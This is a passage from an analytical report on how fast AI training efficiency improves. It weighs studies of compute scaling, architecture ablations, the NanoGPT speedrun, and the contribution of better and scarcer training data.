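Analysts often have to leave out the best closed models because reliable compute figures aren't available. Scher notes that OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. Without a reliable estimate for o1, Grok 3 becomes the starting point, and the later fall looks steeper than it was. Errors in the estimates also bias the result, because the least-compute method selects whichever model seems to have used the least and so tends to select models whose compute was underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200-fold a year because of a couple of wrong entries in the database.

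The samples are also small. Scher based each slope on two to eight models, Ho and colleagues estimated k from 12 models, and Whitfill and colleagues had two families. When Ho and colleagues tried the least-compute method on their own data, they got a median fall in compute of about 10 times a year, with results ranging from 2 to 400 times.

Relying on benchmarks probably inflates the estimates. Developers train new models with current tests in mind, and test questions leak into training data, while older models had neither advantage. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which training compute figures don't include. Ho suspects that training for benchmarks inflates the results only slightly, because the improvements partly carry over to other tasks, but he has no way to measure this.

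Whitfill's more basic objection is that the 2024 fit treats all developers' software as equally good at any given date. If the best-funded developers, who train on the most data, also have the best software, the fit will credit some of their software advantage to data. It will then overestimate β and, since the rate of progress is h/β, underestimate how fast software is improving.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A developer with excellent software may feel no need to scale up, while a weaker rival uses more data to compensate. Data will then look less useful than they are, and software progress will look faster than it is. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of software progress was 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and software quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

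Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimated the rate. Experiments that hold software constant give a β of about 0.37, but the study's fit gave about 0.04, so its estimated growth rate could be nine times too high. If that correction applied in full, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 13 per cent. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the experiments and the fit could differ for many other reasons. The study attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Even so, Ho concedes that the objection could be devastating.

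The two 2025 fits partly avoid this problem, because they estimate the effect of compute within families that share the same software. But they depend on the assumption that a few families represent the whole industry. Experiments in which researchers control the methods and the compute would be more convincing.

### How much do developers differ?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the differences between developers instead of assuming them away. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a revised version of MMLU, and estimated this equation:

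ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The period term covers improvements shared across the industry by a given date. The developer term covers a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder covers what is specific to one model.

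A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so the other effects can be expressed as equivalent increases in compute. Shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times. Among models from the same company, after allowing for release date, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

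Mertens and colleagues' estimate of a company's advantage includes the benefit of teacher models but not the compute used to train them, so not all of that advantage comes from better technique. Microsoft's phi models rely heavily on synthetic text, and the compute used to train the models that generated it probably explains part of Microsoft's lead.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences among the most capable models to training compute. They compare the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 per cent, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5, which scored 85 per cent and used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantage 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, meaning that GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than Llama 2 did.

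The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, came from a third-party website and is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5's true figure was a tenth as large and the other estimates stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall to 2.1 and the remainder would shrink to −0.5, so much of the model's apparent inefficiency could be an error in the estimate. But the general finding doesn't depend on GPT-4.5. Without the third-party figures, DeepSeek-V3 becomes the best model, and compute still contributes about twice as much as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models. Including them made progress at the frontier less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

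Efficiency matters much more for less capable models. The compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold among the main developers and about 8,000-fold when the sample included smaller developers. This fits Scher's finding that catch-up progress is fast.

Software may account for more than 10 to 20 per cent of AI progress, because the share of the differences between models that an input explains depends on how much that input varies among them. In this sample, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. An improvement that every developer adopts at once explains none of the differences between models released at the same time, however useful it is. In the earlier example, software became 3 times as efficient while compute grew fourfold, and software supplied 44 per cent of the improvement. If every developer improved at that pace, software's share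 would still be 44 per cent, even if compute explained all the differences between models released at the same time.

The study's own estimate of shared progress is a factor of 7.5 over roughly 20 months, or a little more than 3 times a year. This is close to the lower estimates in the table, but just as fragile. In the coefficients, the entire gain falls between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. The same calculation gives a factor of about 2 over the whole period for major developers alone, and about 50 for the larger half of their models.

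Compute also plays the larger role in an analysis of change over time, but a less dominant one. According to Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 study, 60 to 95 per cent of the gains came from more compute and training data, and 5 to 40 per cent came from new algorithms.

### Is there a steady rate to measure?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that these rates give a misleading picture of how the technology improves. He says he has no experience of training language models, and he draws much of his case from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correction to its scaling that produced Chinchilla, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.

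Byrnes attributes much of the rest to how the 2024 study measured progress. Some changes help large models more than small ones. Suppose the transformer's advantage over older designs is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. If developers adopted it in 2018 and only trained bigger models for the next seven years, Byrnes argues, the study's method would record an additional tenfold gain in software, even though nobody had improved the algorithms during that time.

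Byrnes also suspects double counting in a widely quoted figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60 to 40 per cent, and its engineers restore it to 60. The company might record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but an outsider who estimates compute from the number of chips at 60 per cent utilisation has already counted that gain as additional compute. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei included, though utilisation has changed little. A commenter on his post listed published figures of 30 to 55 per cent between 2019 and 2025, with no steady rise.

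As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He suggests that this 600-fold fall might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These are rough guesses, chosen to show that his account could fit the fall in cost. On these guesses, better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 times a year, which is slower than most estimates but still fast.

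Byrnes's estimate for algorithms is also uncertain. He first put the gain at 3 to 5 times, then raised it to 10 after readers of his post named techniques he had missed. One reader argued that reinforcement learning should count as efficiency because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it. Byrnes puts reinforcement learning in a separate category, whereas Ho's broader definition of software progress includes it.

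Another reader defended the 2024 method. Its data include models of different sizes from the same years, so in principle the fit can show whether a later model does better than an earlier one with equal compute. If developers had invented nothing after 2018, the fit should show no progress after that. In practice, compute and date are so closely correlated that the fit separates their effects poorly. Ho has since accepted that much of the measured gain may come from applying a few scale-dependent changes at larger scales, but he still puts overall progress at about 10 times a year, partly because of better data and post-training.

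*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a slower and less even pace. It uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the high end of the scores that developers reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models also described later ones well, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. If software had made pre-training compute several times more productive each year on every kind of task, the other limits should have clearly risen too.

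The compute needed for a given capability can fall because of new inventions or because developers are scaling up old ones. The difference matters little for setting a compute threshold, but it matters for forecasting. If growth in training compute slows, gains that depend on scale will slow with it, and a forecast that assumes software progress will stay at 3 or 10 times a year will be too high.

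## Which changes in architecture and training method produced the gains?

Researchers can estimate the rate of software progress from fits to released models, but to identify the inventions behind it, they have to train models with and without a given technique and keep everything else the same. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used such experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Two changes explain most of the gain that Gundlach's team could reconstruct, and both matter far more in large training runs than in small ones.

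### Removing one component at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a working model, or swap it for an older alternative, and train the model again. The component's compute-equivalent gain is the compute the altered model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the complete model needs to reach the same loss.

Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each version, they retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights.

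| Change | Purpose of the component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer instead of after it | Keeps numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Adapts the size of the adjustment to each weight | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
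| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | Transforms values inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | Normalises values with a simpler calculation | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Vary the learning rate during training | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubles efficiency, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains in the table. The team built a "retro" transformer that reversed four modern choices at once. The separate gains predict that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. The predicted gain was 21.7 times, and the measured gain was 7.9 times. Both measured figures come from lines fitted through many runs. Individual training curves would give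 2.7 for the retro comparison and 5.9 for the LSTM comparison, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but both methods give smaller gains than predicted.

The likely reason is that the parts of a model are suited to each other. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the Model T did, because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would overstate the modern engine's contribution.

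An evaluator therefore can't calculate the total gain from a developer's list of new techniques, even if the developer has tested each one. Based on the fitted lines, multiplying the individual gains overstated the total by a factor of about 2.7 in both comparisons. To measure the total, the developer would have to test the complete old recipe against the complete new one.

The ablations also left most of the historical gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research for three changes they hadn't tested, using factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a gain of about 76 times, and the historical gain they were trying to explain is 290 times larger than that.

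### Repeating the test at several sizes

A scaling experiment can show whether a gain changes with the size of the training run. Researchers train small and large models with each method, plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes and compare the slopes. If the new method's line is steeper, its advantage grows with compute, and no single multiplier can describe it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore write the gain as a function, f(C), where the new method needs C / f(C) compute to match the old method at compute C.

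The researchers trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They then fitted a scaling law with a loss floor of 1.9 to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformer lines are almost parallel, so the four modern choices help about equally at every size tested. A separate comparison of optimisers also gave nearly parallel lines.

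The LSTM's line is much flatter. Ten times the compute brings the modern transformer's loss 19 per cent closer to the floor, while an LSTM needs 24 times the compute for the same improvement. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Extending the lines to the training budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

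### The two changes that mattered most

An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at every step. A detail from the first sentence therefore has to survive hundreds of updates to inform a prediction at the end of a page. A transformer instead keeps a representation of every token. To make a prediction, it compares the current position with all the earlier ones and gives the most weight to the relevant ones, an operation called attention.

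Attention also lets the chips process all the tokens of a training text at once, whereas an LSTM must finish each token before starting the next. This saves time but doesn't in itself reduce the number of operations. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this overhead makes transformers a poor choice at low compute, and cites earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales. It estimates a gain of 20 to 50, not far below the extrapolated 77, from the translation results in the original 2017 transformer paper.

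The other change was in how to balance model size and data, from the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues to the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the benefit of this switch. It gives almost no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, and a factor of about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake lasted so long partly because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

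Gundlach and colleagues then extended all their results to the 2023 budget:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360** | **100%** |

The shares are calculated on a log scale because the gains multiply. The total gain of 3,360-fold is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, better tokenisation, many small inventions or errors in their own slopes could explain the difference. Most of the 3,360-fold gain was available only to developers with large budgets. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same reconstruction gives a gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would predict over ten years.

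### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The total depends on extrapolating from very small models to much larger ones. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and training it on about 40 tokens per parameter took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 compute budget is about 65,000 times larger.

Over that distance, a small error in a slope has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25 per cent in either direction. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder check, which also changed the predicted losses inside the measured range, gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. In every case the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain. The experiments are therefore better evidence for which changes mattered than for the size of the total gain.

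The LSTM side of the comparison is less reliable because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did with optimisers. Plain gradient descent seemed hopeless for transformers until researchers found settings that brought it close to Adam, the forerunner of AdamW. However, the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which may have favoured the LSTM because such short passages hardly test its memory.

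The 3.7 figure for rebalancing rests on the assumption that developers followed the 2020 advice and then the 2022 advice, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which advice the developer followed.

### Small tests can mislead in both directions

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, wanted to know whether restrictions on advanced chips could stop AI progress. They divided inventions into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at high compute. They then tested five techniques on models like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

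| Technique | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention shares parts of the attention calculation to save memory, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both made the smaller model less efficient. Sparse attention roughly doubled the compute needed at 50 million parameters but did almost no harm at 110 million, so testing only the smaller model would have been misleading. The results for the larger model may understate both techniques' efficiency, because both ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the paper's own definition.

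Sanderson and colleagues class the first three techniques as compute-independent, but the techniques' combined gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. A test on small models would therefore overstate their value to a developer of large ones. The evidence is thin because the team tested only two sizes and stopped training after 50,000 steps, while a full run takes about 600,000. Gundlach and colleagues saw no such decline in the set of modern techniques they tested, though their models were even smaller.

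FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data. It cut training time for the larger model from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations, so the gain would not appear in a measure of FLOP efficiency.

These experiments did not include the transformer or mixtures of experts, the techniques with the largest estimated gains. For mixtures of experts, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7 to 11 from other published results. The upper figure comes from comparing the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They acknowledge that the two training runs also differed in hardware and other methods. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed a different set of comparisons and estimate a gain of no more than 2. An outsider who knows only that a developer adopted the technique could attribute either estimated gain to it.

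Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress would continue even if the supply of compute stopped growing. Their results support this for small models. But the techniques that helped those models had already lost much of their benefit at 110 million parameters, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much a frontier developer could improve its models without more compute.

### The GPT-2 training record

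Public attempts to reproduce GPT-2 provide a longer record of progress at a fixed, small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress.

The figure probably comes from Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the paper. According to METR (2026), he estimated a 707-fold reduction in training time on fixed hardware, but this includes running the same operations faster, through methods such as 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. METR estimates that FLOP efficiency improved by only 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, which compounds to between 27 and 41 times over seven years and leaves a factor of roughly 20 for faster execution. Multiplying training compute by 700 would therefore greatly overstate the growth in effective compute.

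The 600-fold fall in cost that Byrnes used as a check also reflects cheaper chips and better data, so it is a different quantity. It comes from a January 2026 note by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

The NanoGPT speedrun provides more detailed evidence. It is a public competition to train a model of GPT-2's smallest size to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. The data stay the same, and entrants publish their code. METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. It classified the records with the help of an AI model and found that relatively simple changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting settings, accounted for about 21 of the 31. In a separate breakdown by origin, techniques taken directly from existing papers and libraries contributed a factor of 6.7,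 adaptations of existing work 3.0 and new inventions 1.6.

The Muon optimiser, which originated in the speedrun, has proved useful at much larger scale. The developers of the frontier-scale models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. Other tricks may work only for this particular model. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach notes that the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of them not to scale. As entrants run out of large savings, they put more of their effort into fine adjustments. For example, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds, which beat the previous one by 0.6 seconds.

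Even with such a complete record, the annual rate depends on the starting date. The 31-fold gain in the 22 months after the first entry, in May 2024, is about 6.5 times a year. But that entry used a recipe close to GPT-2's, and METR found that most of the early records applied techniques that leading developers already used. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6 times a year. This is close to the 1.58 times a year that his team's experiments imply for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The two sources agree less well for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, when the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85 times and the speedrun implies 6.77 times.

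The pace within the competition was uneven too. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record reached 3 minutes by January 2025, barely changed until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months.

### The choice of baseline

When an improvement depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method the analyst compares it with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with the same methods. Every model in the series has a gain of 2 over an ordinary transformer, so measured progress is zero. If the baseline is an LSTM, the gain grows by 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale.

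Both rates are correct, but the higher one is no reason to expect next year's transformers to be more efficient than this year's, as in Byrnes's example of a one-time switch to transformers.

An evaluator deciding whether a new model needs fresh tests should therefore compare it with the developer's previous recipe at the new model's level of compute. A lawmaker updating a compute threshold needs a comparison with the methods in use when the threshold was set. A published rate such as "3 times a year" helps neither of them unless its source also gives the older method and the scale at which the comparison holds.

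## How much of the gain comes from better data?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the gains from changing models but not from changing their training data. In a 2026 experiment that varied both, improvements in public data between 2019 and 2025 raised the efficiency of small training runs more than improvements in model design did. It's less clear how far this applies to the largest models, whose training data are mostly private.

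### How developers improve their data

Developers turn web pages into pre-training data by first using software to extract the main text of each page, leaving out menus and advertisements. Removing duplicates and low-quality text then shrinks the collection considerably. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. The team started with 15 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and had 3.7 trillion left after removing exact and near copies. They scored every document with two classifiers, models trained to recognise good text. They then ranked the documents by average score, dropped the bottom 20 per cent and drew most heavily on the top 5 per cent.

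Developers also decide how much of the training mixture comes from each source, such as code, mathematics or a particular language. If a valuable source is small, they can repeat it or use a model to write more text like it. This synthetic text may be a cleaner version of a web page or a new textbook exercise.

Developers post-train models on expert-written examples and in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slide presentations. A supplier builds a copy of PowerPoint for the model to use and hires consultants and designers to write the grading criteria. For programming, suppliers buy companies' code, including past bugs and the engineers' fixes, so that a model can try to fix the same bugs.

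### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that forecasters mislabel most of what they call algorithmic progress. He thinks few changes to algorithms since about 2022 have had a large effect, apart from new kinds of reinforcement learning and late-stage pre-training, which both also depend on data. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger dataset that much more closely matches the skills benchmarks test. He suspects Llama 2 would still perform better on obscure internet forum posts from 2008.

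In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this the best case for data he knows of. He adds that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than algorithms whose benefits grow with scale do. But he isn't sure the explanation works quantitatively, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

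Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Gundlach's team measured loss. A reply to Millidge, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, notes that the first version of the Gundlach team's paper left only a factor of 3.18 unexplained, so data could have contributed at most about a threefold gain in 11 years. It also concedes that better data probably help more with practical tasks than with loss. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes also expects expert data to improve benchmark results and applications but not the prediction of ordinary text. If this is right, a study based on loss will miss much of what developers gain from data.

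Another objection is that researchers haven't tested many recent algorithms. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on Byrnes's post, lists techniques in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach's experiments left out, including new forms of attention and of mixture-of-experts design. Omitting them would make the algorithmic share look too small.

### Crossing old and new models with old and new data

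Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute, and said he would bet heavily that the datasets explain more of the gain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han published a similar experiment in 2026.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public text corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that its developers filtered with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

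Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokenizer and length of text. At each budget they varied the model's size to find the best balance between size and number of tokens. Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to match the score of the 2019 version.

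| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | One-standard-deviation interval for the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Better model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The first two totals are for a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP. The third compounds the yearly gain over six years, and it is much smaller than the 44 that multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give. The two improvements therefore seem to overlap, and data's share of the total depends on which change the analyst makes first. If the data change first, they account for a factor of 12 and the model for only 1.25, which puts data's share at 92 per cent on a logarithmic scale. That share falls to 52 per cent if the model changes first, because the model then accounts for a factor of 3.7 and the data for about 4.1.

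Patel and Han describe the gains from recipe and corpus as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of the two at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88 per cent of the variance in scores. But they ran each combination only once, and effects on scores can add even when savings in compute don't multiply.

The result also depends on the test. Models trained on The Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because such material doesn't help much with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile might well have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

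They are cautious about applying the ratio to frontier models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one may benefit from almost any text, so filtering could matter less at scale. They also think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and reducing memory use. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure that benefit. The result also depends on their choice of one recipe and one corpus a year, and they tested no synthetic or expert-written data.

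At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough. A much bigger run would have to repeat it many times, which would increase the advantage of modern corpora. The gain from model recipes depends on how well researchers tune them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between architectures can nearly disappear after careful tuning, even in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate and consider the model figure more uncertain than its interval suggests.

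*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* still describes the differences between most datasets as moderate, but its current version cites this experiment as a sign that newer datasets could matter more. The experiment is good evidence that filtering made public text much more useful for small models, but weak evidence for any particular split between data and algorithms at the frontier.

### Adding quality to scaling laws

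Ordinary scaling laws treat every token as equally useful. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality term, Q, which equals 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data get worse:

L = L∞ + A / P^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ)

P is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To estimate γ, Subramanyam and colleagues trained small language models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens and corrupted up to half of the samples by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. Q was the share of samples they left intact. The fit gave a β of 0.396 and a γ of 0.401. Since the two are nearly equal, halving the quality does about as much harm as halving the data, as if the model learned nothing from the corrupted samples. They conclude that effective data fall more slowly than quality because γ is below 1, but their equation requires γ to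 be less than β for this to be true. Their translation models meet that condition, with a ratio of γ to β of about 0.7.

The formula is clear, but random noise poorly represents the flaws in real web text. A page can be grammatical and still be useless, repetitive or false, and researchers have no agreed way to assign it a value of Q.

Liu and colleagues used real text and included repetition. They estimated how much "information" a model gains from each quality group:

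information = f × M × log(K) × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

M is the number of unique tokens in the group, R is the average number of times the model trains on them, and K is the total number of training tokens. The value per token, f, is higher for better groups, and λ depends on the size of the model. Each repetition adds less than the last. The total across groups predicts the loss.

They fitted the law to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, then predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion. The average error was 0.15 per cent and the largest 0.96 per cent. Because loss changes so slowly with information, the largest error is equivalent to misjudging the information by about a quarter. The predictions were still much better than those of a law based on compute alone, which predicted too low a loss for large models trained on repeated text.

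The best choice of data also depends on the size of the run. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 2,000 runs at Apple, compared strict and loose quality filters. Up to about 5 billion training tokens, the top 5 per cent of documents gave the best results. After that, the top 10 per cent did better because the smaller set had been repeated too often. By 30 billion tokens, the top 10 per cent gave a loss of 2.33 and the top 1 per cent a loss of 2.80. A developer that chose its filter in a small experiment could easily pick one too strict for the full run.

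### Is good text running short?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper projects that developers will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they train models on far more tokens than is optimal for the models' size. Villalobos also estimates that usable text on the internet grows by less than 10 per cent a year.

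A simple calculation gives similar dates. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024. If the largest datasets grow 2.5-fold a year, they reach 100 trillion tokens in 2026, 300 trillion in 2027 and 1,000 trillion in early 2029. A tenfold difference in the estimated stock moves the date by only two and a half years. Most leading developers no longer publish their token counts, so outsiders can't tell how close those developers are to the limit.

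The best text is already scarce. The top 5 per cent of Liu and colleagues' filtered English text is about 185 billion tokens, so a training run as long as Llama 3.1's would have to repeat it 84 times. Other languages, code and books add to the supply, but not enough to avoid repetition.

How many times developers can usefully repeat training data depends on what else is in the mixture. Earlier research found that they could repeat a whole dataset about four times with almost no loss of value. Sedova and colleagues found that a scarce source could usefully appear 15 to 20 times when the rest of the mixture was fresh. But *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that, in the usual formula for repeated data, the effective amount of data can't exceed a fixed ceiling however many passes the model makes.

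Patel and Han see this as a reason to doubt that their measured gains will continue. Most of their corpora are selections from the same web archive, and filtering a fixed stock of text can improve the data only so far. Progress in pre-training might then depend on how well synthetic text can replace new human text, which their experiment did not test.

### Spending on experts and environments

Developers can also pay for new data. Ho estimates that data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, including spending on RL environments, is in the billions of dollars. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that Scale AI, a supplier, took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024, which is consistent with Ho's estimate. It also says that developers outsource environments partly because copying existing websites is slow.

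Mercor, a newer company that hires doctors, lawyers and scientists to train models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. About 91 per cent came from model developers, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor claims to pay experts $111 an hour on average and more than $4 million a day in total, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. At that hourly rate, $4 million would buy about 36,000 hours of work a day.

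These are large sums, but compute costs more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. One researcher who discussed the question with Patel thinks AI progress would be less than 25 per cent slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on data made by people. The researcher's reasons are that companies spend far more on researchers and experiments, that AI models can increasingly build environments themselves, and that skills carry over from one field to another.

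Data could still be very important. The twelvefold gain in Patel and Han's experiment came from research on better ways to collect and filter public text, which doesn't require experts to write examples. The price of expert data is therefore a poor guide to how much data contributes overall.

### How could an evaluator measure data quality?

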